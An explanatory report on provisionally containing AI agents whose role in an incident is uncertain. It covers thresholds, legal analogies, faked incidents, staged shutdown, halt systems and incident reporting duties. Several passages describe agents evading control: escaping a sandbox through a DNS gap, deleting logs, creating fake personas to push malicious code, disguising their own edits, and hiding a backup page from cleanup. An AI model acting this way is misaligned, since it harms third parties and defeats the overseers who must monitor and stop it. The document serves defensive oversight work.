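A clean result would reduce the probability from 30% to about 8%, which is below the threshold, so the check is worth an hour's wait. Waiting is only slightly better than containing the agent during the check. If the fixed cost were $5,000 instead of $20,000, containing the agent first and checking while it was stopped would be cheaper.

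A weaker check might not be worth waiting for. If a clean result only halved the odds, the probability would still be about 18%. The host would contain the agent whatever the result, so it should act immediately and run the check afterwards.

Mungan argues in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that the medical model recommends too little testing because it treats every test as positive or negative, although many give a result on a scale. Evidence about agents is often on a scale too. A replay in which the agent deletes the table in 80 of 100 runs should change the host's mind more than one in which it does so in five. Someone who recorded both as "positive" would underestimate the value of running the replay.

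Hammar's *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) examines when to act against a possible computer intrusion as evidence arrives over time. It proves that, in its model, thresholds determine the best times to take defensive action. Its method outperformed leading alternatives in a replica of a system with 31 servers.

The evidence needed for containment can also depend on whether a person makes the decision. *Agentic SABRE* (2026), a design for detecting ransomware, alerts a person at a lower level of risk than it requires for automatic containment, which it allows only when the risk estimate is also fairly certain. The simple rule leaves out this uncertainty. That matters if a person could quickly improve a weak estimate, but some agents do their damage too fast for an alert to help.

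### The court test for interim injunctions

Judges also have to restrain people before deciding who is right. In *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, the US appeals judge Posner (1986) tried to express their reasoning as a formula. Hospital Products, which made surgical staplers, had announced that American Hospital Supply was no longer its distributor, although the contract had just been renewed. The distributor, which held between $10 million and almost $30 million of unsold stock, asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to keep the contract in force until trial.

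In Posner's view, a judge should "minimize the costs of being mistaken". The judge should grant the injunction only if

P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd,

where P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge agrees. If the two harms are equal, the plaintiff needs a better than 50% chance of winning.

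The court's formula differs from the containment rule in two important ways. First, it counts only irreparable harm, meaning harm that damages awarded after trial wouldn't make good. Hospital Products was close to insolvency and might have been unable to pay damages, so the distributor's loss counted. The distributor had posted a $5 million bond to cover losses from a mistaken injunction, which reduced the irreparable harm to Hospital Products. Second, the formula counts the harm from an injunction only if granting it was a mistake, while the containment rule counts the harm from containment either way, because tenants lose the repair service even if the agent is responsible. With the earlier figures and attribution two hours away, the court's formula would give a threshold of 26% instead of 35%.

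Judge Swygert objected in dissent that the inputs were guesses: "We are never told how to measure P or Hp or Hd." He thought the formula would give judges a false sense of security. Posner accepted that courts usually can't put numbers on these factors, and said the formula was an aid to analysis, not a new legal standard. Another judge noted in the Seventh Circuit's *Ball Memorial Hospital, Inc. v. Mutual Hospital Insurance* that the court had since reaffirmed the traditional tests.

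Judgements about whether to contain an agent can differ widely, as they did in the two courts that considered Amazon's request to stop Perplexity's AI shopping agent. The agent shopped on Amazon through its users' accounts. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a district court granted a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026. PPC Land reports that the court found Amazon would probably suffer irreparable harm without one. In August the appeals court overturned the injunction. Retail Insight Network reports that the appeals court thought irreparable harm, the balance of hardships and the public interest all favoured Perplexity. Nobody disputed whose agent it was, so the courts' disagreement was not about attribution.

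Swygert's objection also applies to the containment rule, but rough figures can still be enough. With a day until attribution, the threshold in the first example is 12%. If the harm were half the estimate and the hourly cost of containment twice the estimate, the threshold would be 44%. A host that thought the agent 60% likely to be the source should contain it under either set of figures. At 20%, the answer would depend on which guesses were right, and the host would do better to look for a cheaper measure than to refine its estimates.

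The stapler case also suggests that an order meant to be temporary may do lasting damage. Hospital Products dismissed its employees after a short-term order on 19 June 1985 and was in receivership by 25 June, a week before the injunction hearing. The majority doubted that the later injunction had caused the bankruptcy, but Swygert thought it might have helped destroy the company. A small business that depends on an agent might not survive a few weeks without it, even if investigators then cleared the agent.

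### Faked incidents

If suspicion alone can stop an agent, a rival can fake an incident to disable it. A 12% threshold makes this easier, because the rival needs only enough false evidence to raise reasonable doubt about the agent. In the example, disabling the agent would cost $116,000 in a day.

People already misuse systems that act on complaints. Techdirt's *Vietnamese Duo Hit With Injunction After 117,000 Bogus DMCA Claims* (2024) reports that Google sued two people in Vietnam for using at least 65 accounts to make false copyright claims against rival T-shirt sellers and others, covering more than 117,000 web addresses. In *Taking legal action to protect users of AI and small businesses*, Google said the claims had led to the removal of over 100,000 businesses' websites. In 2026, a merchant on Amazon's British site said a rival had used false counterfeit complaints to get his account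 suspended. PPC Land notes that nobody has confirmed this, and that Amazon suggested a different reason for the suspension.

Attackers can also target automated safety systems directly. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) describes altering harmless images so that an AI safety filter classes them as dangerous and refuses legitimate users. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes targeting the accused agent instead. If told that its correct work is wrong, the agent may "fix" the supposed fault by deleting files or weakening security. Investigators should therefore be careful about asking a suspected agent to repair the damage.

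A staged incident can look more convincing after containment. If the deletions stop when the host stops the agent, the agent seems responsible, but a rival who staged them to get the agent stopped would also have no reason to continue. Investigators should therefore consider whether someone is faking the incident, particularly if the evidence is easy to forge and one company gains from the shutdown.

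Refusing to act on suspicion would remove the rival's opportunity, but it would also protect agents that really are causing harm. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm and found that in about 80% of them nothing had stopped the system. This suggests people often stop AI systems too late or never. But the incidents come from a database of harms caused by AI, so they provide little evidence of how often people stop harmless systems.

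Graded measures reduce what a rival can gain by faking an incident. In the example, withdrawing an agent's right to delete for a day costs its deployer $5,000, which would hardly be worth the trouble of a fake. *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (2023) models a defender who starts with the least disruptive action and blocks all outside access only as a last resort. But the attackers in that model try to avoid detection, while someone faking an incident wants to be noticed, so the results don't show how well graded measures would resist fakes.

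Railways use a similar approach. Perez explains that a passenger alarm on a modern British train applies the brakes at a platform, but between stations it alerts the driver, who decides where to stop. This limits the disruption from a false alarm, but it can also make people think nobody is responding. At Holland Park in London in 2013, about thirteen passengers climbed onto the track from a smoke-filled train after pulling the alarm and seeing no response. A host that responds to a report with a small, invisible restriction should tell whoever made it what the host has done.

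**Quick review** limits how long faked evidence can keep an agent contained. Perez proposes that emergency orders to stop AI activity should expire after a short period unless officials show again that they are needed. The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill introduced in July 2026, would let a company ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and require a decision within five days, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. Five days of containment would cost $500,000 in the example, so the decision might come too late for a small deployer. Reviewers also need evidence that a faker couldn't have planted, and they may not be able to get it before the deadline.

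**Penalties for false reports** have a mixed record. Misusing a British train alarm carried a £5 penalty in 1933 and is still an offence, yet one operator recorded 219 malicious activations in 2018, causing more than 4,100 minutes of delay. US copyright law also penalises false claims, but Techdirt says the penalty has "no real teeth". TorrentFreak's *Google Wins Lawsuit Against Scammers Who ‘Weaponized’ DMCA Takedowns* shows that a large company can win such a case, but only after identifying the people responsible. The victim of a faked agent incident would likewise have a second attribution problem, because someone would have to find out who faked it before anyone could be punished. Heavy penalties might also discourage honest people from reporting harm when they aren't sure of the cause.

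A bond like the distributor's could compensate a deployer whose agent was stopped by mistake, without proof that anyone lied. It would work better in a dispute between two large companies than in one brought by a tenant whose records have disappeared, because few tenants could afford to post a bond.

Nobody appears to have tested these safeguards against people who stage incidents to stop someone else's AI agent. A company could run such a test on its own agents by having one team fake incidents while another decides which agents to contain without knowing which incidents are real. The company could then compare how much harm each safeguard prevented with how often the fakes led to containment.

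## Provisional containment measures

Provisional containment is a temporary, reversible restriction that someone places on an agent, account or credential before knowing the cause. No single organisation can impose every kind. In Dana's case, the host controls its database and the keys to it, the property company can pause the agent, and the model provider can cut off every agent that uses its model.

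### From preserving logs to pausing a model

The least disruptive step is to preserve logs. The host, the company and the provider each turn off automatic deletion and copy the records they have. This does not break anything, though it does not stop any harm either. Each organisation should limit who can read the copies. They undo the step by deleting the extra copies when the case closes. The host can ask everyone to preserve records at the same time, because asking does not accuse anyone of causing the harm.

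Next, the company could add monitoring, so that a person or another model checks the agent's actions as they happen. The agent's work continues as before, and the company can switch the monitoring off at any time. But monitoring prevents harm only if whoever gets the alert can act fast enough. It also adds to computing costs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the extra computing at roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. Under a rule the paper describes, staff who receive a top-priority alert have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity, even if they haven't identified the cause.

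If the company requires human approval, the agent proposes an action and a person decides whether it goes ahead. The company could require approval for deletions but not for merges. Approval slows the work, and it fails as a safeguard if the approver is Dana and she ordered the deletions. The approver also needs to see the exact command, because the agent's summary may be wrong. The company can lift the requirement for one type of action at a time.

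A rate limit reduces the damage while people investigate. If the host allowed the key to delete only 20 records an hour, deleting 40,000 would take 2,000 hours, or about 83 days. The limit has to count records, not commands, since one command can empty a whole table. Limiting every kind of action could delay emergency repair requests. The host can raise the limit gradually.

Removing a tool or network access stops all work that depends on it, including legitimate work. An agent that still has its task may look for another way to complete it, as OpenAI's agents did in July after staff rebuilt their package server. Restoring a permission takes seconds, but the company should first ask whether the agent ever needed permission to delete in order to merge.

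Revoking a credential stops the agent, any thief who has the key, and any other program that shares it. Connections already open may keep working until the host closes them. The host shouldn't reactivate the old key later, since a thief may have a copy. The company has to get a new key and install it wherever it used the old one. Revocation can also produce evidence. If someone tries the old key while the agent is paused, either a thief has it or the company has forgotten a program that uses it.

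Pausing the instance stops all work by that copy of the agent, so a person has to take over the repair requests. Resuming it is simple, but by then its information may be out of date. Unless it rereads the records first, it could send a plumber to a boiler that someone fixed six hours earlier.

The most disruptive measure is to pause every agent on the same model. This makes sense if the fault probably lies in the model, or if many copies are passing each other instructions. But it also stops the agents of customers who have nothing to do with the incident. The provider can lift the pause by readmitting customers or tasks in groups. If the model is open-weight, nobody can pause all its copies.

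Here is what each measure would do under the four explanations:

| Measure | Agent acted alone | Operator directed it | Outsider hijacked it | Impostor used its key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve logs | Keeps evidence, stops nothing | Keeps evidence, if the operator can't edit it | Keeps the hidden instruction | Keeps evidence, mostly at the host |
| Add monitoring | Catches repeats | Catches repeats, but the operator may change methods | Catches repeats | Works only if it covers the account |
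| Require approval | Stops harm the approver recognises | Fails if the operator approves | Stops harm the approver recognises | Works only if the host enforces it |
| Limit the rate | Slows the harm | Slows the harm | Slows the harm | Works only if the host enforces it |
| Remove tools or network access | Stops acts that need them | Stops them until the operator finds other access | Stops them, and may cut off the hijacker | Works only if the host restricts the account |
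| Revoke the key | Stops use of the account | Stops it until the operator gets another key | Stops use of the account | Stops use of the account |
| Pause the instance | Stops that copy | Stops it until the operator starts another | Stops that copy, but the hidden text remains | Does nothing |
| Pause every agent on the model | Stops other copies with the same fault | Stops them until the operator switches models | Stops them, but another model may obey the same text | Does nothing if the impostor doesn't use that model |

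While the cause is unknown, the host should first restrict the database account, because this limits both the agent and any impostor using a stolen key. A limit built into the agent's software wouldn't affect an impostor who connects directly to the database. Whether to pause the agent as well depends on the probability threshold and on how much harm could still occur under the account restrictions.

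### Stopping an agent without losing the evidence

A hasty shutdown can erase the evidence in the agent's working memory, but leaving the agent running gives it time to do more damage. A workable order is to take a snapshot, isolate the agent, and then stop it.

1. **Snapshot.** Staff copy the memory and disk of the machine while the agent is running. They also save the list of tasks waiting for it and the session number that the model provider uses.
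2. **Isolate.** They cut the machine's network connections. If the agent uses a hosted model, this also cuts it off from the model, so it can't plan a response. An agent that could still think and act might delete log files, as OpenAI's agents did in July.
3. **Stop.** They pause the agent, check that the snapshot opens properly, and only then shut the program down.

The snapshot will contain working keys and tenants' letters, so staff should store it securely and never start it with a live network connection. Some laws also restrict how much a company may alter a system after a serious incident.

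Taking the snapshot first delays containment. If it takes ten minutes and the harm costs $50,000 an hour, the delay costs about $8,300, and the evidence may well be worth that. If the agent is deleting thousands of records a second, staff should isolate it first and copy the memory afterwards. They would lose some details of its open connections but keep most of the other evidence. Staff can often avoid choosing between containment and evidence, because the host can withdraw the account's permission to delete without touching the machine where the agent runs.

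### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute had to contain agents it was running itself, during tests that Anthropic later analysed. The institute was comparing two simulated networks and tested seven models on them in 122 runs. To measure the most the models could do, staff had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

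According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, on the morning of 28 July. The evaluation team started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found that the agent had proposed a malicious code change to a real open-source project. The institute declared a security incident and disabled internal access to its most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended all the evaluation runs and isolated the relevant machines.

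Staff quickly found serious misconduct in one run and stopped all of them. They could do this because halting a test causes little harm to anyone outside the institute. Over the following hours and days, they reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and expert reading, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in the same run.

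One Mythos 5 agent was mainly responsible for the most serious actions. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake people, and used them to pressure a real maintainer into approving the malicious code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also sent files and messages to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code.

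The maintainer refused the change without needing to know whether a person or an AI agent was behind the accounts, because the code was unacceptable either way. One member of the public who suspected that the code was malicious opened it in an isolated environment built for that purpose. The institute found no evidence that real-world harm resulted, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

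The institute contained the agents quickly once it noticed them, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert. Its monitoring was designed to protect its systems in general and didn't cover the evaluation in real time. Monitoring the runs live could have saved far more time than shutting the agents down faster. The institute is now adding live monitoring and tighter network controls.

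### What a pause leaves running

Ending the runs didn't remove what the agents had left on the internet. One agent had posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol also used a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left publicly accessible. Pausing the agent that posted the token wouldn't have stopped others from using it.

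Whoever pauses an agent therefore also has to revoke any credentials it created or exposed, and ask other companies to remove what it left with them. The institute worked with GitHub to do this and to notify the users the model had contacted. The institute informed OpenAI on 3 August, six days after the alert. Earlier notice lets a provider check sooner whether the same model is misbehaving elsewhere.

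An agent may also have delegated work to other agents. IT Brief New Zealand describes an OpenAI model that launched a second session of Codex, the company's coding agent, from inside its own session. Pausing the first session might not stop the second. METR (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board that OpenAI's agents used in July, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face. Pausing one would have left its messages available to the rest. Agents can also store notes outside their owner's systems. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* describes an agent that created a backup page on the wiki with a name starting "ZZZ" to delay its deletion in an alphabetical clean-up.

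Scheduled jobs are easier to overlook. Suppose Dana's agent had written a script to delete apparent duplicates at four every morning. The script doesn't use a language model, so it would still run even if the company paused the agent and the provider closed its account.

To find everything that might survive a pause, staff could:

1. Turn off whatever starts new copies, including schedulers and services that automatically restart a stopped program. Otherwise these may replace each copy that staff stop.
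2. Use the action log to list every agent, job and account that the paused agent created, then do the same for each agent on the list.
3. Take snapshots of those agents, isolate them and stop them, and cancel the jobs.
4. Keep watching for the same keys, accounts and network addresses, because the log may be incomplete.

### Halting an agent in the middle of a task

A sudden stop can also leave work half finished. To merge two records, Dana's agent might copy the details from one to the other and then delete the first. If the company pauses the agent between these steps, the tenant has two records that look current. If the agent deletes first, a pause may leave the tenant with none. An agent paused while changing a repair appointment might have cancelled one plumber without booking another.

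If the current step is harmless, staff can let the agent finish it, then pause the agent before the next one. If that step is causing the harm, they should stop it immediately and have a person repair the result, starting with anything urgent for tenants. They shouldn't ask the agent to do the repairs while it might be the cause.

A record of completed steps makes this much easier. Temporal's *See what’s happening. Control what happens next*, a post promoting the company's workflow software, describes an order that a customer has paid for but nobody has started to fulfil. Staff who can see which steps finished can restart the order without charging the customer twice. Developers can also reduce the risk in advance by grouping database changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. A person still needs to check actions outside the database, such as phoning a plumber.

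### OpenAI's autumn pause and halt system

On 20 September 2026 a research model that OpenAI was training found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses. The model was supposed to be offline, but it used the gap to ask an outside chatbot a question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic shutdown should have followed, but it failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually. If this was a top-priority alert, the 30-minute rule OpenAI had announced in August should have ended the run about two hours sooner.

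OpenAI knew which run was responsible, but other runs might have been able to escape through the same gap or a similar one, so it suspended training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models. The pause lasted until 1 October, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). During the pause, OpenAI investigated the cause and added blocks in two independent layers.

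OpenAI now has a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives 35 seconds as the longest time between a decision to stop a job and the end of the model's output. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how it works:

1. The monitoring system sends Control Room the identification number of the job.
2. Control Room marks the job as stopped.
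3. The next time the job asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses.

OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay, which occurs because the software briefly stores earlier permission checks. The refusal happens where the model runs, so it works even if the researcher who wrote the job didn't include a way to stop it. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses every request until Control Room is working again.

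A 35-second halt would have made a large difference on 20 September, but the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. Control Room also stops only the model's output, so commands the agent has already sent and scripts it has scheduled may still run. The company would have to withdraw permission for fast, irreversible actions in advance.

Refusing all requests when the halt system fails is a sensible default for research, where a false stop mostly wastes time and money. It would be riskier for an agent that sends engineers to tenants without heating, because a fault in the halt system, or an attack on it, could stop the service everywhere. Control Room covers OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and OpenAI's customer services have separate shutdown controls.

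### Ending containment

Whoever imposes a restriction should write down who can lift it, when it expires, what evidence would justify lifting it, and in what order the agent will get its permissions back. In an emergency, they can do this just after acting.

Each restriction needs a named decision-maker and a deputy for nights and weekends. In Dana's case, one person at the host would decide on the database restrictions, and one at the company would decide on the pause. Neither Dana nor whoever built the agent should make these decisions, because both have an interest in the outcome.

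The more harm a restriction does, the sooner it should expire. Pausing the agent does far more harm than withdrawing its right to delete, so the pause should expire sooner. The company could let the pause expire after 24 hours unless the decision-maker renews it and gives a reason. The agent could then return to handling repair requests, but it shouldn't regain the right to delete until someone decides to restore it.

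The evidence for release has to show that the harm is unlikely to recur under any explanation that is still credible, but it doesn't have to settle attribution. If the agent may have acted alone, the company could replay the task many times with the new permissions. If a tenant's letter may have hijacked the agent, the replays should include that letter and variations on it. If Dana may have given the order, someone else should approve risky actions. If a thief may have had the key, the company needs a new one, and the host should check whether anyone is still trying to use the old key.

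OpenAI's conditions for ending its September pause were less precise. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes the company as saying it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". TechSpot gives two more specific conditions, validating the fixes and completing further adversarial testing. OpenAI was judging its own work, and the pause was delaying its products. During the pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. An outside reviewer could check such documentation more easily than the company's confidence.

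Tests for release should include serious attempts to break the new restrictions. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to attack its strengthened containment. The models found escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication between tasks that should have been isolated.

Reviewers should also consider what an action could have done, as well as what it did. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI found new controls caught far more unwanted actions by one model and missed only low-severity ones. One example was a command that would have ended every process the model was allowed to end on its machine. It did no damage because it timed out before running, but that is weak evidence that the next such command would be harmless.

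Releasing an agent in stages limits the harm if it is released too early. After the July attack, OpenAI paused research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then restored a more limited way to run code and reviewed each job separately, moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first. Some paused work can also stay stopped when the rest resumes. When the pause ended, OpenAI didn't resume training the model that escaped in September, because it planned to start a new run with changes to improve the model's alignment.

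Dana's agent could return in four stages:

1. It passes on repair requests, and can read tenant records but not change them.
2. It proposes merges, and someone other than Dana approves each one.
3. It merges without approval, up to a fixed number of records an hour.
4. It regains the right to delete, if the company can show that the work requires it.

The company might keep the agent at each stage for a week. If the agent tries to delete records before the last stage, the host blocks the command, and the agent goes back to the first stage while the company examines the log.

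## Reporting, investigation and liability while the cause is open

While Dana's agent moves back through these stages, the property company may have to report to several authorities. Some reporting duties depend only on the harm and start as soon as somebody notices it. Others start once a company has reason to link the harm to an AI system, which can be long before it has proof.

### Reporting duties and their deadlines

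If the company operates in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation gives it 72 hours to tell the data protection authority about a breach of personal data that puts people at risk, though it can send details later. Destroying tenants' records is a breach no matter who did it. Under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, operators of important services have 24 hours to send an early warning, in which they must say whether they suspect a malicious act. They can revise that suspicion in a fuller notice two days later.

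Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems. These include deaths, serious harm to property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The duty falls on the company that developed the system and put it on the market under its own name. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, that company has to report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". There are also outer limits, which run from when the developer or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

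- 15 days in ordinary cases
- 10 days if someone has died, with a report due as soon as either company suspects a causal link
- two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement

The Act sets no percentage for a reasonable likelihood, but this test is easier to meet than attribution. Suppose the property company thinks there is a 40% chance that its agent acted alone, a 30% chance that an outsider hijacked it, a 20% chance that Dana gave the order and a 10% chance that a thief used the key. The agent carried out the deletion under every explanation except the last, so the probability of a link between the agent and the harm is 90%. If the agent were a high-risk system and the harm were serious enough, its developer would have to report without knowing which explanation was true.

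The first report can be incomplete, with a full one to follow. The developer then has to investigate, but it must tell the authorities before taking any investigative step that alters the system and could affect a later inquiry into the causes. Pausing Dana's agent probably wouldn't break this rule, but rewriting its instructions to see whether the deletions stopped might break it. Investigators could try that on a copy instead.

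The duty in Article 73 probably covers no systems yet. It has applied since 2 August 2026 under the timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, but the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed to December 2027 or later.

act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that Article 55 already requires the companies that make the largest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". It adds that, according to the European Commission, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A company that feared otherwise would have a reason to wait until it was certain of the cause.

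The article sets no deadline in days, and companies and regulators can disagree about what it covers. In September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on the RubyGems incident, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law is unclear about how severe an incident has to be. OpenAI did file a report on the German wiki that its agents had taken over in the spring and used to exchange messages. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Commission wouldn't say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't judge whether the delay was undue.

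The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models is more specific. Its deadlines range from two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and start when the company learns that its model was involved.

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The term covers death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act uses similar categories but has a shorter reporting deadline.

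| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A reasonably likely link between a high-risk system and a serious incident | Immediately, and within 2, 10 or 15 days | 2 August 2026 on paper, 2 December 2027 in practice |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving one of the largest general-purpose models | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025, enforceable from 2 August 2026 |
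| California, SB 53 | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Knowledge of a critical safety incident, or facts that support a reasonable belief in one | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

### Whether anyone had to report before 20 July

On 20 July, Hugging Face and OpenAI connected the break-in with OpenAI's test. Before then, OpenAI could not have had a duty to report an attack that it didn't know its agents had carried out. Hugging Face knew about the break-in, so if the intruder had reached personal data, any duty it had under data protection law would have started even though the attacker was unknown.

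But OpenAI had known about earlier misconduct inside its own network, and its staff could have reported that without first settling attribution. If the network scan of 27 June had counted as a critical safety incident, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face. If the count had started on 5 July, when staff discovered the server takeover, the deadline would have been 20 July. New York's 72-hour deadline, had it applied, would have fallen on 8 July, counting from the same discovery, three days before the agents got in.

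These events probably didn't meet either state's definition. Nobody was hurt, and taking over a server isn't necessarily deception. The clearest signs of deception, the false entries in the agents' transcripts, became known only in August. A report to California might not have helped Hugging Face, because the law doesn't require the emergency office to warn companies that could be targeted next.

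Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the July incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. OpenAI did disclose the July incident to the AI Office. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that other lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents at all. One difficulty is that the Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the EU market, while an unreleased prototype carried out most of the activity in the July incident.

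These rules leave a gap because they apply only after serious harm. A duty to report whenever a developer's own agents gain unauthorised access would have applied by 5 July at the latest. It would also produce many more reports. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, from May 2026, documented 44 incidents in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments and attempts to hide evidence. A regulator could handle that number, particularly if minor incidents required only a short first report.

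### What authorities can order in the meantime

Once a national authority receives an Article 73 report, it has seven days to take appropriate measures. Under Article 79, if an authority has sufficient reason to think that an AI system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it evaluates whether the system complies with the Act, even without an incident report. If it doesn't comply, the authority orders the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it within no more than 15 working days. If the company does too little, the authority can provisionally restrict or ban the system in its country. The measure counts as justified unless another member state or the Commission objects within three months. Article 82 lets an authority demand changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous.

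The authority can do all this without knowing who caused a particular incident, because it only has to judge whether the system is dangerous. The procedure suits a product whose faults keep causing incidents at different companies while each company blames its own staff. It is too slow to stop an agent that is already deleting records.

The AI Office has some faster powers. Under the July 2026 amendments, published on the EU's law database EUR-Lex, it can order a company to keep data and documents, explain its system and give access to it. The Office can also inspect business premises, seal records and question staff. It can do this after a complaint or on its own initiative, even before it opens a formal investigation. An order to preserve records may be the most useful of these powers while the cause is still unknown. The Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income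 or turnover on companies that defy its orders.

These powers cover systems whose model and software come from the same company or corporate group. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) lists some exceptions. If different firms made Dana's agent and its model, a national authority would be in charge instead.

The AI Office also supervises general-purpose models themselves. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to require companies to reduce risks and, in serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

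So far the Office has mostly requested information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates its first formal requests to 24 August. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews story, says the Office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about their summer incidents because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

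### The first public notice

A company often has to tell the public about an incident before it knows the source, as Hugging Face did on 16 July. Its notice accurately described what the intruder had done, but included a wrong guess about the model and no technical traces for other companies to check.

In Dana's case, the host might publish something like this on the first day:

> At 02:14 today, an account that a customer had set up for an AI agent deleted 40,000 records from one database. We have high confidence in the time and the account because two separately kept logs match. We withdrew the account's right to delete at 02:31. We have found no effect on other customers, but we are still checking. We don't know who or what gave the command, and we have low confidence in any explanation. The agent may have acted on its own, followed someone's instructions or been hijacked by text it read,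 or someone may have used a copy of its key. There may also be an explanation we haven't considered. The command came from the address listed below, and we ask anyone who has seen connections from it to call our security team. We will post an update by noon tomorrow and mark every correction to this notice.

The notice gives the observed facts first, so they remain useful even if every theory about the cause is wrong. It doesn't name Dana, her employer or the model. The promise to mark corrections matters because others copy early reports. When Hugging Face corrected its technical timeline on 30 July, anyone comparing versions could see that it had cleared the Berkeley researchers.

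The host should leave out the wording of any hidden instruction it finds, since someone could reuse it against other agents. Pustozerova and colleagues, who gathered 23 experts' views on how to report attacks on agents, warn that incident reports can leak sensitive data and that attackers may target the reporting systems. They recommend that a full report describe the agent's memory and who changed it, its tools and permissions, its degree of autonomy, and any work it passed to other agents. Most of these details belong in the confidential report to the authorities.

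If a company discovers that its own agent was the source, it should give separate dates for when it noticed something wrong and when it knew it was responsible. OpenAI's first statement blurred these dates, because it described how OpenAI internally discovered the agents' attack on its own systems. According to California's later complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

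### Who investigates

A company's notice of an incident depends on its own investigation, even though the company may be to blame. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's 28 July proposal for outside researchers to investigate agents after such incidents. Under the proposal, AI companies would log every incident in which an agent defied its users or developers, and independent researchers would lead or closely review the investigation of the worst ones.

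METR wants these investigations to establish what the agent did and how its reasoning changed along the way, including whether it tried to deceive people, whether copies of it colluded, and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. They should then look for the origin of the behaviour. Particular training runs may have rewarded it, for example, in which case a repair to the test environment would leave the cause in place. For this work, METR asks for:

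- the ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour
- complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident
- interviews with staff
- permission to run automated searches over the training data, to see how often similar incidents occurred during training
- for the deepest investigations, models retrained without parts of the data, to show what those parts contributed

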